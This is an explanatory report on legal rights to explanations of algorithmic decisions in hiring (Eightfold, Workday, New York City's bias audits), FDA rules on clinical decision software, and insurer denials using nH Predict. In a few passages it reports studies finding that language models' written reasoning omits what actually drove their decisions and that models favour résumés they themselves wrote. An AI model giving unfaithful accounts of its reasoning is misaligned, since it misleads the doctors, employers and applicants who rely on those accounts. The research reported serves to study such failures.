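None of these is a reason for the score. The Act requires the rejection notice to state that the agency didn't make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. The duty to list the key factors behind a score applies only to credit scores. When an applicant asks an agency for his file, the Act lets the agency withhold "risk scores or predictors", a phrase that could easily describe a match score. If it does, he would have to rely on the employer's copy.

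A copy can still help an applicant find errors. Suppose the applicant ranked 34th, who scored 2.5, has a professional licence, but his copy shows that the software recorded none. He can dispute the entry and tell the employer before it rejects him.

Even if every entry is right, the applicant has the inputs and the result without the calculation that connects them. The clerk could tell the borrower with 470 points where she had lost points because each line had a maximum. Eightfold advertises more than 50 variables, and the applicant doesn't know the weight of any of them. He may have lost the most on the estimate of whether he would accept the job, a question he could have answered if anyone had asked him. To find out, someone would have to change one entry at a time and run the score again, which only Eightfold or an employer with access to the system can do.

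### Eightfold's defence

Eightfold moved to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing mainly that the FCRA doesn't cover software that analyses information applicants provide for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, Polenberg (2026) similarly argues that a company that sells database software doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it. He says the court should ask who gathered the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system.

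He also argues that an AI tool produces output only when somebody activates it, so its developer hasn't supplied a report. This argument fails as it stands, because a credit bureau also produces a report only when a lender asks for one.

His question about who gathered the information is better. If the software reads only the résumé and the job description, it is hard to distinguish from a spreadsheet on the employer's computer. If it adds information from other websites or other employers, Eightfold is supplying something the employer never had, which is much closer to what a credit bureau does. The CFPB made about the same distinction in a 2024 circular on hiring scores. The plaintiffs cite that circular, although the bureau has since rescinded it, as TechSpot's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* notes. The Act also exempts information solely about dealings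 between the person and whoever makes the report, and the court may have to consider this exemption, according to National Law Review. The exemption would hardly cover data from LinkedIn.

Much therefore depends on where the data came from. A court usually can't settle a disputed fact on a motion to dismiss, so the plaintiffs have a reasonable chance of surviving this one.

Damages for a wilful violation of the FCRA are $100 to $1,000 per person, so a class of a million applicants could claim at least $100 million. California's equivalent law has a minimum of $10,000 per person. However, the Supreme Court held in 2007 that a company that follows a reasonable but mistaken reading of the FCRA doesn't violate it wilfully, and Eightfold's reading is easier to defend now that the circular has been rescinded. Damages this large encourage companies to settle, and a settlement would leave the meaning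 of "consumer report" uncertain. *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (Akin Gump, 2026) gives the details of the case, which is now in federal court. It was still open on 1 October, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) listed it among the suits testing the liability of software companies.

Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would apply only to outside companies that score applicants. An employer that runs its own LLM on its applicants' résumés doesn't supply a report to anyone else, so the FCRA wouldn't apply and those applicants would learn no more than they do now.

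### Discrimination claims in *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026). His résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, from which a model could infer his race. He sued Workday in February 2023, and other applicants have joined him. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the plaintiffs argue disparate impact, which doesn't depend on intent.

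Mobley's lawyers argued that Workday is responsible because it acts as an agent of the employers that rejected him, and in July 2024 Lin allowed the claims to proceed on that theory (Law and the Workplace (2025)). Workday argued that its customers set the criteria and make the decisions. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the allegation that Workday's products recommend whether to hire someone was enough to overcome that argument.

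On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were. She disagreed because California law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in hiring, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Applicants in other states may be able to use that law too, since Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Lin struck out a new theory that Workday was itself an employer. One plaintiff may argue that the tools infer illness from signs such as medical leave, even though a recruiter's letter might describe the leave only as a gap in employment. These rulings determine what the plaintiffs may try to prove, but no court has found that the software discriminates.

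A disparate-impact case can eventually force a defendant to explain its use of a scoring tool to a judge, though not to each applicant. If the plaintiffs prove that the tool disproportionately rejects Black applicants, the main federal employment discrimination law requires the defendant to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The defence to an age claim is easier to establish. Opacity can also count against the defendant, because plaintiffs normally have to identify which part of the hiring process caused the disparity, but they can challenge the whole process if its parts can't be separated for analysis.

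The plaintiffs also get discovery, in which each side can demand the other's records. An individual applicant would learn from a notice like Colorado's that software had scored him. The plaintiffs can use discovery to learn which employers enabled a disputed feature, what data it was trained on, and how often applicants from different groups passed the screening. Many applicants didn't know which employers had enabled the features. In declarations for the plaintiffs, people described rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of them and from nearly 500 that hadn't, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

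Workday cites the similar outcomes at the two sets of employers in its favour, but they are weak evidence either way, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been rejected. A better test would compare the share of older applicants who advanced at one employer before and after it switched the feature on. That requires applicants' ages, which Workday says the discovery records do not contain. Lawyers might estimate ages from graduation dates, but this would be laborious and inexact. The plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Even court-ordered disclosure may not reveal bias if the records were not designed for checking it.

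The next hearing is on 9 March 2027. The plaintiffs want to represent classes that Workday thinks would include millions of people, and Workday wants to break up the group of more than 15,000 who have already joined the age claim. It argues that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer configures them differently. If Judge Lin agrees, most of these people would have to sue alone, and few could afford the statistical analysis. The plaintiffs say employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, and a pattern across that many decisions is hard to detect from one person's case.

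The plaintiffs' claims go back to 2020, before most employers had heard of LLMs. One of the features grades how well a résumé's skills match a job posting. The ruling on agents would matter just as much to a company selling an LLM that does the same thing.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to make some of this evidence public without a lawsuit. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or recommends candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates at least ten business days in advance that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess, but it doesn't have to explain why it rejected them.

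For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the overall median, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If 330 of 600 men and 170 of 400 women score above the median, the rates are 55% and 42.5%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.425 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.77. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the result and keep using the tool.

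The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not have tested Mobley's claims about age and disability. A perfect ratio also would not help the applicant whose licence the software overlooked, because a tool can make that mistake equally often for every group.

The law has also been easy to ignore, because it covers only employers that rely heavily on the tool, and they judge for themselves whether they do. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is defying the law or doesn't think it applies.

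*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement depends on violations being found. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that a tool scored them. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, three quarters of the calls never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

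### Experiments with résumés

Researchers can run tests on AI screening models that rejected applicants can't. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) varied the names and other signs of race and sex on résumés. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate seemed to remove bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

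That is the opposite of what Mobley alleges and of what Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found earlier. They tested models that convert text into numbers and compare documents, which is close to the first step in Eightfold's method. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85% of their comparisons. Plaintiffs therefore can't assume that a result for one system applies to another, and employers can't treat an audit that found no bias in last year's model as evidence about this year's. Removing names wouldn't solve the problem, because Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer a candidate's background from his college.

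They also read the models' written reasoning and found no sign of the bias. In the loan tests, too, the models often left out what had changed their decisions.

Some influences on AI scores have nothing to do with any protected group. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that LLMs favour résumés they wrote over human-written ones of similar quality. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, candidates who used the same LLM as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. A 10% chance would therefore rise to between about 12% and 16%. New York's audit wouldn't test for this effect, and the right to dispute a consumer report wouldn't correct it, because every fact in the file would be true. Simple changes that made it harder for a model to recognise its own writing cut the bias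 by more than half, but an employer would make them only if it knew about the problem.

Employers usually answer that a recruiter makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) tested how well human review protects against biased recommendations. In the study, 528 people chose between equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. The participants weren't deciding about real jobs, and 90% was the highest rate, so working recruiters may follow biased recommendations less often. But when candidates are evenly matched, a recruiter has little besides the recommendation to base a choice on, and she can't disagree with the AI about low-ranked applications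 she never opens.

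## Medical software whose advice a doctor must be able to check

Under American law, software that advises doctors isn't a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and the software meets three other criteria. Otherwise, it can be a device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the company may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it.

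The explanation goes to the doctor, so patients gain no right to one. The exemption also covers only software that gives advice about care, not software that insurers use to decide what to pay for.

In surveys by the American Medical Association, 66% of physicians said they used AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier, though only 12% used it to help with diagnosis. The surveys counted every kind of AI, including tools that write up visit notes. OpenEvidence, whose LLM answers doctors' questions with citations to the medical literature, announced in 2025 that investors had valued it at $3.5 billion and that more than 40% of American physicians used its product daily. The company had an obvious interest in a high number, though *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of doctors working with AI, cites the announcement. None of these figures measures how often an LLM's answer changes a patient's treatment,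 and all of them are at least a year old.

### Four criteria for an exemption

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software for clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device. The software must meet four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

| Criterion | What it requires | Software that fails |
|---|---|---|
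| Inputs | It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors | A program that measures a nodule on a CT scan |
| Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines | A program that relies on genetic data of no established relevance |
| Support | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | An insulin calculator for patients |
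| Independent review | It is meant to let the professional review the basis for its advice, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it | A sepsis alarm that leaves no time for review |

The input criterion excludes a lot of software from the exemption. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor counts as a pattern. An LLM that analyzes a radiologist's written report can qualify, but one that analyzes the scan can't. Many leading LLMs can do both, so the same model may be exempt in one product and part of a device in another.

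The FDA recommends that a company satisfy the independent-review criterion by stating what the software is for, which patient data it uses, how it works, what data the developers relied on and how well it performed in validation studies. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and flag anything missing or unexpected. The FDA adds that understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient" helps the doctor. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not its design is secret, so they cover both of Rudin's causes of opacity.

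Medical point scores easily meet this criterion because a doctor can add up the points herself. But under the FDA's 2022 guidance, a score for the risk of a specific disease failed the support criterion, because the agency regarded a single score as a specific diagnostic output rather than as support for a decision. One of the most interpretable tools in medicine could therefore formally be a device, although a separate FDA policy spared many simple calculators.

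Companies decide for themselves whether their software qualifies, though they can ask the FDA for its view. At a public meeting in March 2026, FDA staff said the agency might request the results of usability tests if it doubted that doctors could review a product's advice. The staff had no recommendations on how to design such tests.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The 2022 guidance had influential critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee. They argued that some of its conditions had no basis in the statute and held back useful products, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. It still listed the corrected version as current in September.

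| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation or risk score | Fails the support criterion | Still fails, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail both the support and the independent-review criteria | Count only under independent review |
| Description of the method | A summary of the "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach" |
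| Background information in plain language | Inputs, logic or methods, datasets and validation | Underlying sources, with the most relevant information first |

The FDA used to object to single recommendations because it thought they encouraged automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. It thought doctors would consider the alternatives more carefully if they saw a list. But Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* points out that software might have struggled to offer a second diagnosis when a patient's history made the first unmistakable.

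The agency seems to apply the new exception generously. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), its slides for the March meeting, includes an example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Doctors can often choose among several suitable antibiotics, so "only one option" apparently doesn't mean that every alternative would be wrong. Because such software is still legally a device, a future FDA could start enforcing the rules again without any action by Congress.

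The FDA now considers urgency under the independent-review criterion, by asking whether the doctor has time to examine the basis for the software's advice. Had urgency remained part of the support criterion, an urgent tool that failed only that criterion could have escaped regulation, because the FDA now overlooks some such failures. The FDA tolerates software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but not the same software predicting that risk over the next 24 hours. Staff added that some 24-hour predictions might still leave the doctor enough time.

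Another new example covers software that drafts a report summary from a radiologist's written findings, including a specific diagnosis based on guidelines. The FDA will not regulate this software if a professional reviews, revises and finalises the draft, but it will if the software also analyses the image. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the added examples might affect the growing use of LLMs for summaries. The review works well when it is done by the radiologist who wrote the findings, since she knows what the summary should contain. A doctor who has seen only the summary has nothing to check it against, like the credit officer who never opened the bakery's loan file.

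Under the new wording on methods, the doctor learns less. Medmarc sees it as giving leeway to developers of AI software, whose logic is difficult to describe on a label. A company could perhaps describe an LLM's general approach in one sentence, saying that the model searches medical guidelines and drafts an answer. Because that description would be the same for every patient, it wouldn't explain why the model gave any particular advice.

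### Whether citing a guideline is enough

Someone at the March meeting asked how the independent-review criterion applies to LLMs. FDA staff replied that such software "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. Their answer does not settle whether citations are enough.

Suppose an LLM reads the record of an 82-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. It recommends the blood thinner apixaban at the reduced dose and cites the drug's official prescribing information. According to that source, doctors should halve the usual dose if the patient meets at least two of three criteria: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine (a measure of kidney function) of at least 1.5 mg/dL. The man weighs 74 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1. His doctor reads the source, sees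 that he meets only the age criterion, and prescribes the full dose, catching the mistake without knowing how the model made it.

The best argument for accepting citations is that a doctor mainly needs to know whether the advice is right, whereas a refused borrower wants to know what the lender actually did. The doctor can often check the advice against a standard outside the model. The word "basis" in the statute can reasonably mean the evidence that supports a recommendation.

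It can also mean whatever led the software to make the recommendation, which a citation doesn't show. Suppose a guideline accepts four drugs for high blood pressure, and the LLM puts one of them first because the notes mention that the patient lives alone. The guideline supports all four equally, so a doctor who checks the citation finds nothing wrong. *Walk the Talk?* reports a similar case, in which a patient's living conditions influenced the model's answers but its explanations often didn't mention them. A citation also can't show what the model overlooked, such as a scanned letter about a bad reaction to the drug, so the doctor would have to read the record herself to find it.

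Two of the FDA's examples of software that fails this requirement support different readings of it. One program ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies. It fails because it doesn't give the doctor the full studies or identify those that best match her patient, which better citations would mostly fix. The other program uses an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Among other faults, it doesn't show the doctor which "key variables" influenced its recommendations. Citations wouldn't fix this, because they wouldn't show what drove the output.

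So citing guidelines probably satisfies the criterion when a published rule and a few facts about the patient determine the answer, as with the dose of apixaban. Citing them is much less convincing when the model ranks several acceptable options or weighs a long record. The company would then have to find out which facts affected the recommendation, for example by rerunning the model on altered records, because the model's own list of key variables might not reflect what it actually used.

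A company could satisfy both readings of "basis" with the design discussed earlier, in which the LLM only extracts the facts and an ordinary program applies the guideline. The FDA's example of acceptable software for kidney failure shows the doctor how the patient's facts match a guideline's criteria and whether any expected information is missing.

### Whether doctors catch the errors

The exemption assumes that doctors who can check advice will do so, and that checking protects patients. Older experiments gave reasons to doubt this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first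 ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

In a 2023 experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explaining a model's predictions helps clinicians. Hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some received predictions from a model deliberately biased, for instance, towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) also reports that the heat maps did not remove the effect.

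A heat map shows which part of an image a model relied on but not what it inferred from that part, so a written explanation might work better. Several newer experiments have tested LLMs.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six cases. For one group, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. That group's average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions, according to Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical technology. If the cases counted equally and the whole difference came from the three flawed ones, accuracy on those was about 23 points lower. Both groups had AI help, so the trial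 compares bad advice with good advice and doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with none.

That trial didn't vary the explanations, but a study of citations comes close to testing the FDA's criterion. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each passage supported the LLM's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

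The citations were informative, since the LLM was right on 92.9% of questions when at least one passage appeared to support it and on 65.8% when none did. The trouble came when an unsound answer looked well supported. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong:

| The physician's view of the citations | Kept the right answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No passage supported the LLM | 23 of 25 | 92.0% |
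| At least one passage supported the LLM | 8 of 23 | 34.8% |

A citation can concern the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the physicians often missed the difference. These numbers are small, however. The study also did not assign citations at random, so physicians who were already unsure of their answers may have been more willing to see support for the LLM's. It had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the overall improvement may have come from a second look. Still, it is the closest available evidence on whether citations let doctors check advice. The physicians had to judge every passage before they could continue, whereas busy doctors may not open the sources at all.

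The most favourable result for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work on 20 cases each, either without an LLM or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The FDA would regulate a product like this because it reads scans, but the results are relevant to explanations generally.

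| What the radiologist saw | Gain in accuracy over no LLM | Cases the LLM got wrong | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 5 of 20 | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 points (not significant) | 7 of 20 | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 4 of 20 | 30.4% |

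The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. For the five possible diagnoses, the last two columns refer to the first one listed.

Spitzer and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice and correct a model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. When the LLM's diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% if it contained errors, which suggests that many weren't checking the reasoning closely. Part of the advantage of radiologists who saw the reasoning may have come from the LLM, which was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. An analysis that adjusted for the LLM's correctness still favoured the reasoning, but the reasoning made no significant difference on cases where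 the LLM was right in every format or wrong in every format.

The results for lists matter more for the FDA, which in 2022 preferred a list of options to a single recommendation because it expected a list to reduce automation bias. In this trial, lists were associated with more automation bias. In three of the seven cases where the LLM's first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list, yet radiologists still tended to pick the one at the top. With so few cases, and different ones in each group, the trial doesn't prove that lists are worse, but it weakens the case for treating a list as a safeguard. This gives the FDA's change of policy some support that the agency didn't have in January.

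None of these experiments took place during actual patient care, and doctors may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in clinics. The researchers tried to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and did little better than guessing. That is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the LLM's text, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

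The FDA's criterion arguably also protects the wrong thing, because a doctor who overrules a model that is usually right may introduce more errors than she removes. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, the LLM alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. *AI Consilium* describes earlier trials in which doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone, and a 2026 trial with the same pattern. The argument is more pressing now that the leading models are much stronger than GPT-4.

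A doctor often knows things that aren't in the written case, such as that a patient has stopped taking a drug the record still lists. She needs to see what the model relied on to tell whether this matters. A company that thinks its software is safer when doctors simply follow it can apply to the FDA as a device maker and present its evidence. The exemption is for software whose advice doctors can check for themselves, so it would make little sense to grant it because the software is reliable.

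### What record vendors must disclose

A separate federal rule gives doctors information about some of these tools, whether or not the FDA regulates them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health record software. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to National Law Review. In January 2024, ONC (2024) published a rule called HTI-1, which added requirements for predictive tools in those products.

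Vendors had until 31 December 2024 to provide "source attributes" for each such tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists these attributes, which include the tool's developer, funder, intended use and unsuitable uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Vendors must also disclose whether the tool uses demographic data or information about social circumstances. Doctors must be able to open a plain-language description from within the record system.

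The rule defines a predictive tool as one that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. This is broad enough to cover an LLM that recommends treatments. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that vendors don't have to include predictive tools, and that the duty applies only to the ones they supply. The rule therefore doesn't help a doctor who looks up a question in a separate app on her phone.

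These disclosures describe the tool in general. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) reasonably compares them to a nutrition label. A doctor treating an 84-year-old could learn from them that the developers had trained the tool mostly on people under 65, and give its advice less weight, but she couldn't learn why it recommended a particular drug for this patient.

ONC has proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would eliminate 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. One revision would "fully remove" the requirements for even these disclosures, which ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* calls AI model cards. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency's reasons are a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

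The point about usefulness is plausible for doctors, because few would open a page about training data during a ten-minute appointment. But a hospital committee that chooses and tests software for hundreds of doctors can make much better use of that information. A year or so was also a short time to demonstrate a clinical benefit.

ONC still described HTI-5 as a proposal in late August 2026, and its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that the change would take effect only with a final rule. Until then, vendors must keep providing the source attributes. If ONC removes them, a hospital that wants to know how a vendor trained an exempt LLM will have to rely on the FDA's nonbinding labelling recommendations or write a disclosure requirement into its contract.

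## Health insurance denials made with algorithms

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for care, federal rules usually entitle patients, not just their doctors, to specific reasons. Most disputes over denials made with algorithms have so far involved Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. The government pays the bills in traditional Medicare, while private insurers provide the same basic benefits in Medicare Advantage. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get approval before treating the patient.

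### What the insurer must explain

The explanation depends on the type of plan and the type of refusal:

| Refusal | Who gets the reasons | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denies a service or payment | The patient | Specific reasons in readable language |
| Medicare Advantage denies prior authorisation, except for drugs | Also the doctor or hospital, since January 2026 | A specific reason |
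| Medicare Advantage stops paying for a nursing-home stay | The patient, if she appeals | Detailed reasons for ending cover |
| An employer's health plan denies a claim | The patient | Specific reasons and the plan terms behind them; more on request |

The patient's right in the first row is an old one, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard timeframes and notice requirements for organization determinations*. The second row comes from CMS-0057-F, a rule the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) released in January 2024. From January 2027, patients will also be able to retrieve the reason through an app, according to eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*. The American Society of Hematology notes that the rule doesn't cover traditional Medicare or most commercial insurance.

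CMS declined to define "specific reason", according to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*. McDermott's *CMS Final Rule Impacts Payers’ Approval and Denial Practices* lists CMS's examples, which include citing a coverage criterion and noting that the documents didn't support the plan of care. These reasons are not equally useful to a surgeon, who knows what to send if told that the file contains no record of physiotherapy but has to guess if told only that the documents were insufficient.

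Insurers must also publish their denial rates each year and the share of requests they approved after an appeal. But they combine all services in these figures, so nobody can use them to compare nursing-home care with knee surgery, or refusals that involved an algorithm with those that didn't.

Employer plans must tell patients more in one respect. If a plan relied on an internal rule, guideline or "similar criterion" to deny a claim, it must disclose that criterion or offer a free copy, according to the eCFR. If the denial was based on medical necessity, the plan must explain the clinical judgement as it applies to the patient's circumstances, or offer to do so.

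### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over nH Predict, which belongs to naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth acquired. nH Predict is a prediction model, not an LLM, and estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* allege that the insurer used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for nursing-home stays. Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (2023) that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

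UnitedHealth says the tool helps guide care and doesn't decide coverage. In court, it has called the plaintiffs' assumption that it does a "faulty premise". No judge has yet ruled on who is right.

The best-known figure in the case is an alleged 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes a social media post that presented the figure this way. The allegation is narrower. *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports it as a claim that more than 90% of denials, and more than 80% of prior-authorisation denials, were reversed when patients appealed.

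A high reversal rate on appeal doesn't show what share of all denials were mistakes, or whether an algorithm caused them. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 20 of them, and 18 appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 90%, but the appeals have exposed only 18 wrong decisions out of 1,000. The 980 denials that nobody appealed could all be right, if only patients with strong cases appealed, or mostly wrong, if sick and elderly people gave up. The high reversal rate is still a good reason to examine them.

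### What survived and what UnitedHealth must disclose

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law adds to contracts. UnitedHealth had stated in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs can try to prove that it broke that promise.

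The case is therefore about who made the decisions, not whether the patients received adequate reasons. If UnitedHealth had promised less in its documents, the plaintiffs might have had no claim left. An insurer that lost such a case could rewrite the promise, but it would still have to follow Medicare's rules.

UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused in September 2025, according to Becker’s *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. On 9 March 2026 it decided what the company must hand over, in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026):

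| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | It may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, who developed it, and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Projected savings on care after hospital, and documents on buying naviHealth for that purpose | Its overall revenue and profits |
| Staff | Performance, pay and disciplinary records of those who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
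| Oversight | Its AI review board's documents on the tool, and the members' names | |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into its use of AI on these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

Without the data, rules and code, the plaintiffs' experts can't change one fact in a patient's file and run the tool again. That would be a serious loss if the patients were asking why the model predicted 16 days and not 25, but it matters less for whether staff obeyed the prediction. If the records show both dates, an expert could compare the predicted end of each stay with the date payment stopped. A close match would suggest that staff obeyed the predictions, though it could also mean that the predictions were good. Staff records could help separate these explanations, for example by showing whether managers marked people down for departing from the prediction.

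The order also covers documents from 2017 onwards, two years before UnitedHealth says it started using the tool, so the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. The court cited a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That fits the plaintiffs' account, but the company started using naviHealth's services and the tool at the same time, so the rate alone can't show which caused the increase.

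In May the court gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents and reset the timetable for the plaintiffs' attempt to represent a class. UnitedHealth has since asked to add a new defence, more than a year after the deadline. In August the plaintiffs argued in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had not been diligent.

### Whether a doctor's signature explains a refusal

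Before a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another qualified professional must review the decision, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulation. The insurer must also consider the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes, and it can't refuse basic benefits using criteria that the rules don't allow. If it uses its own criteria, it must publish them with the evidence and rationale. Under these rules, an insurer would struggle to defend a refusal based only on a prediction from what happened to similar patients.

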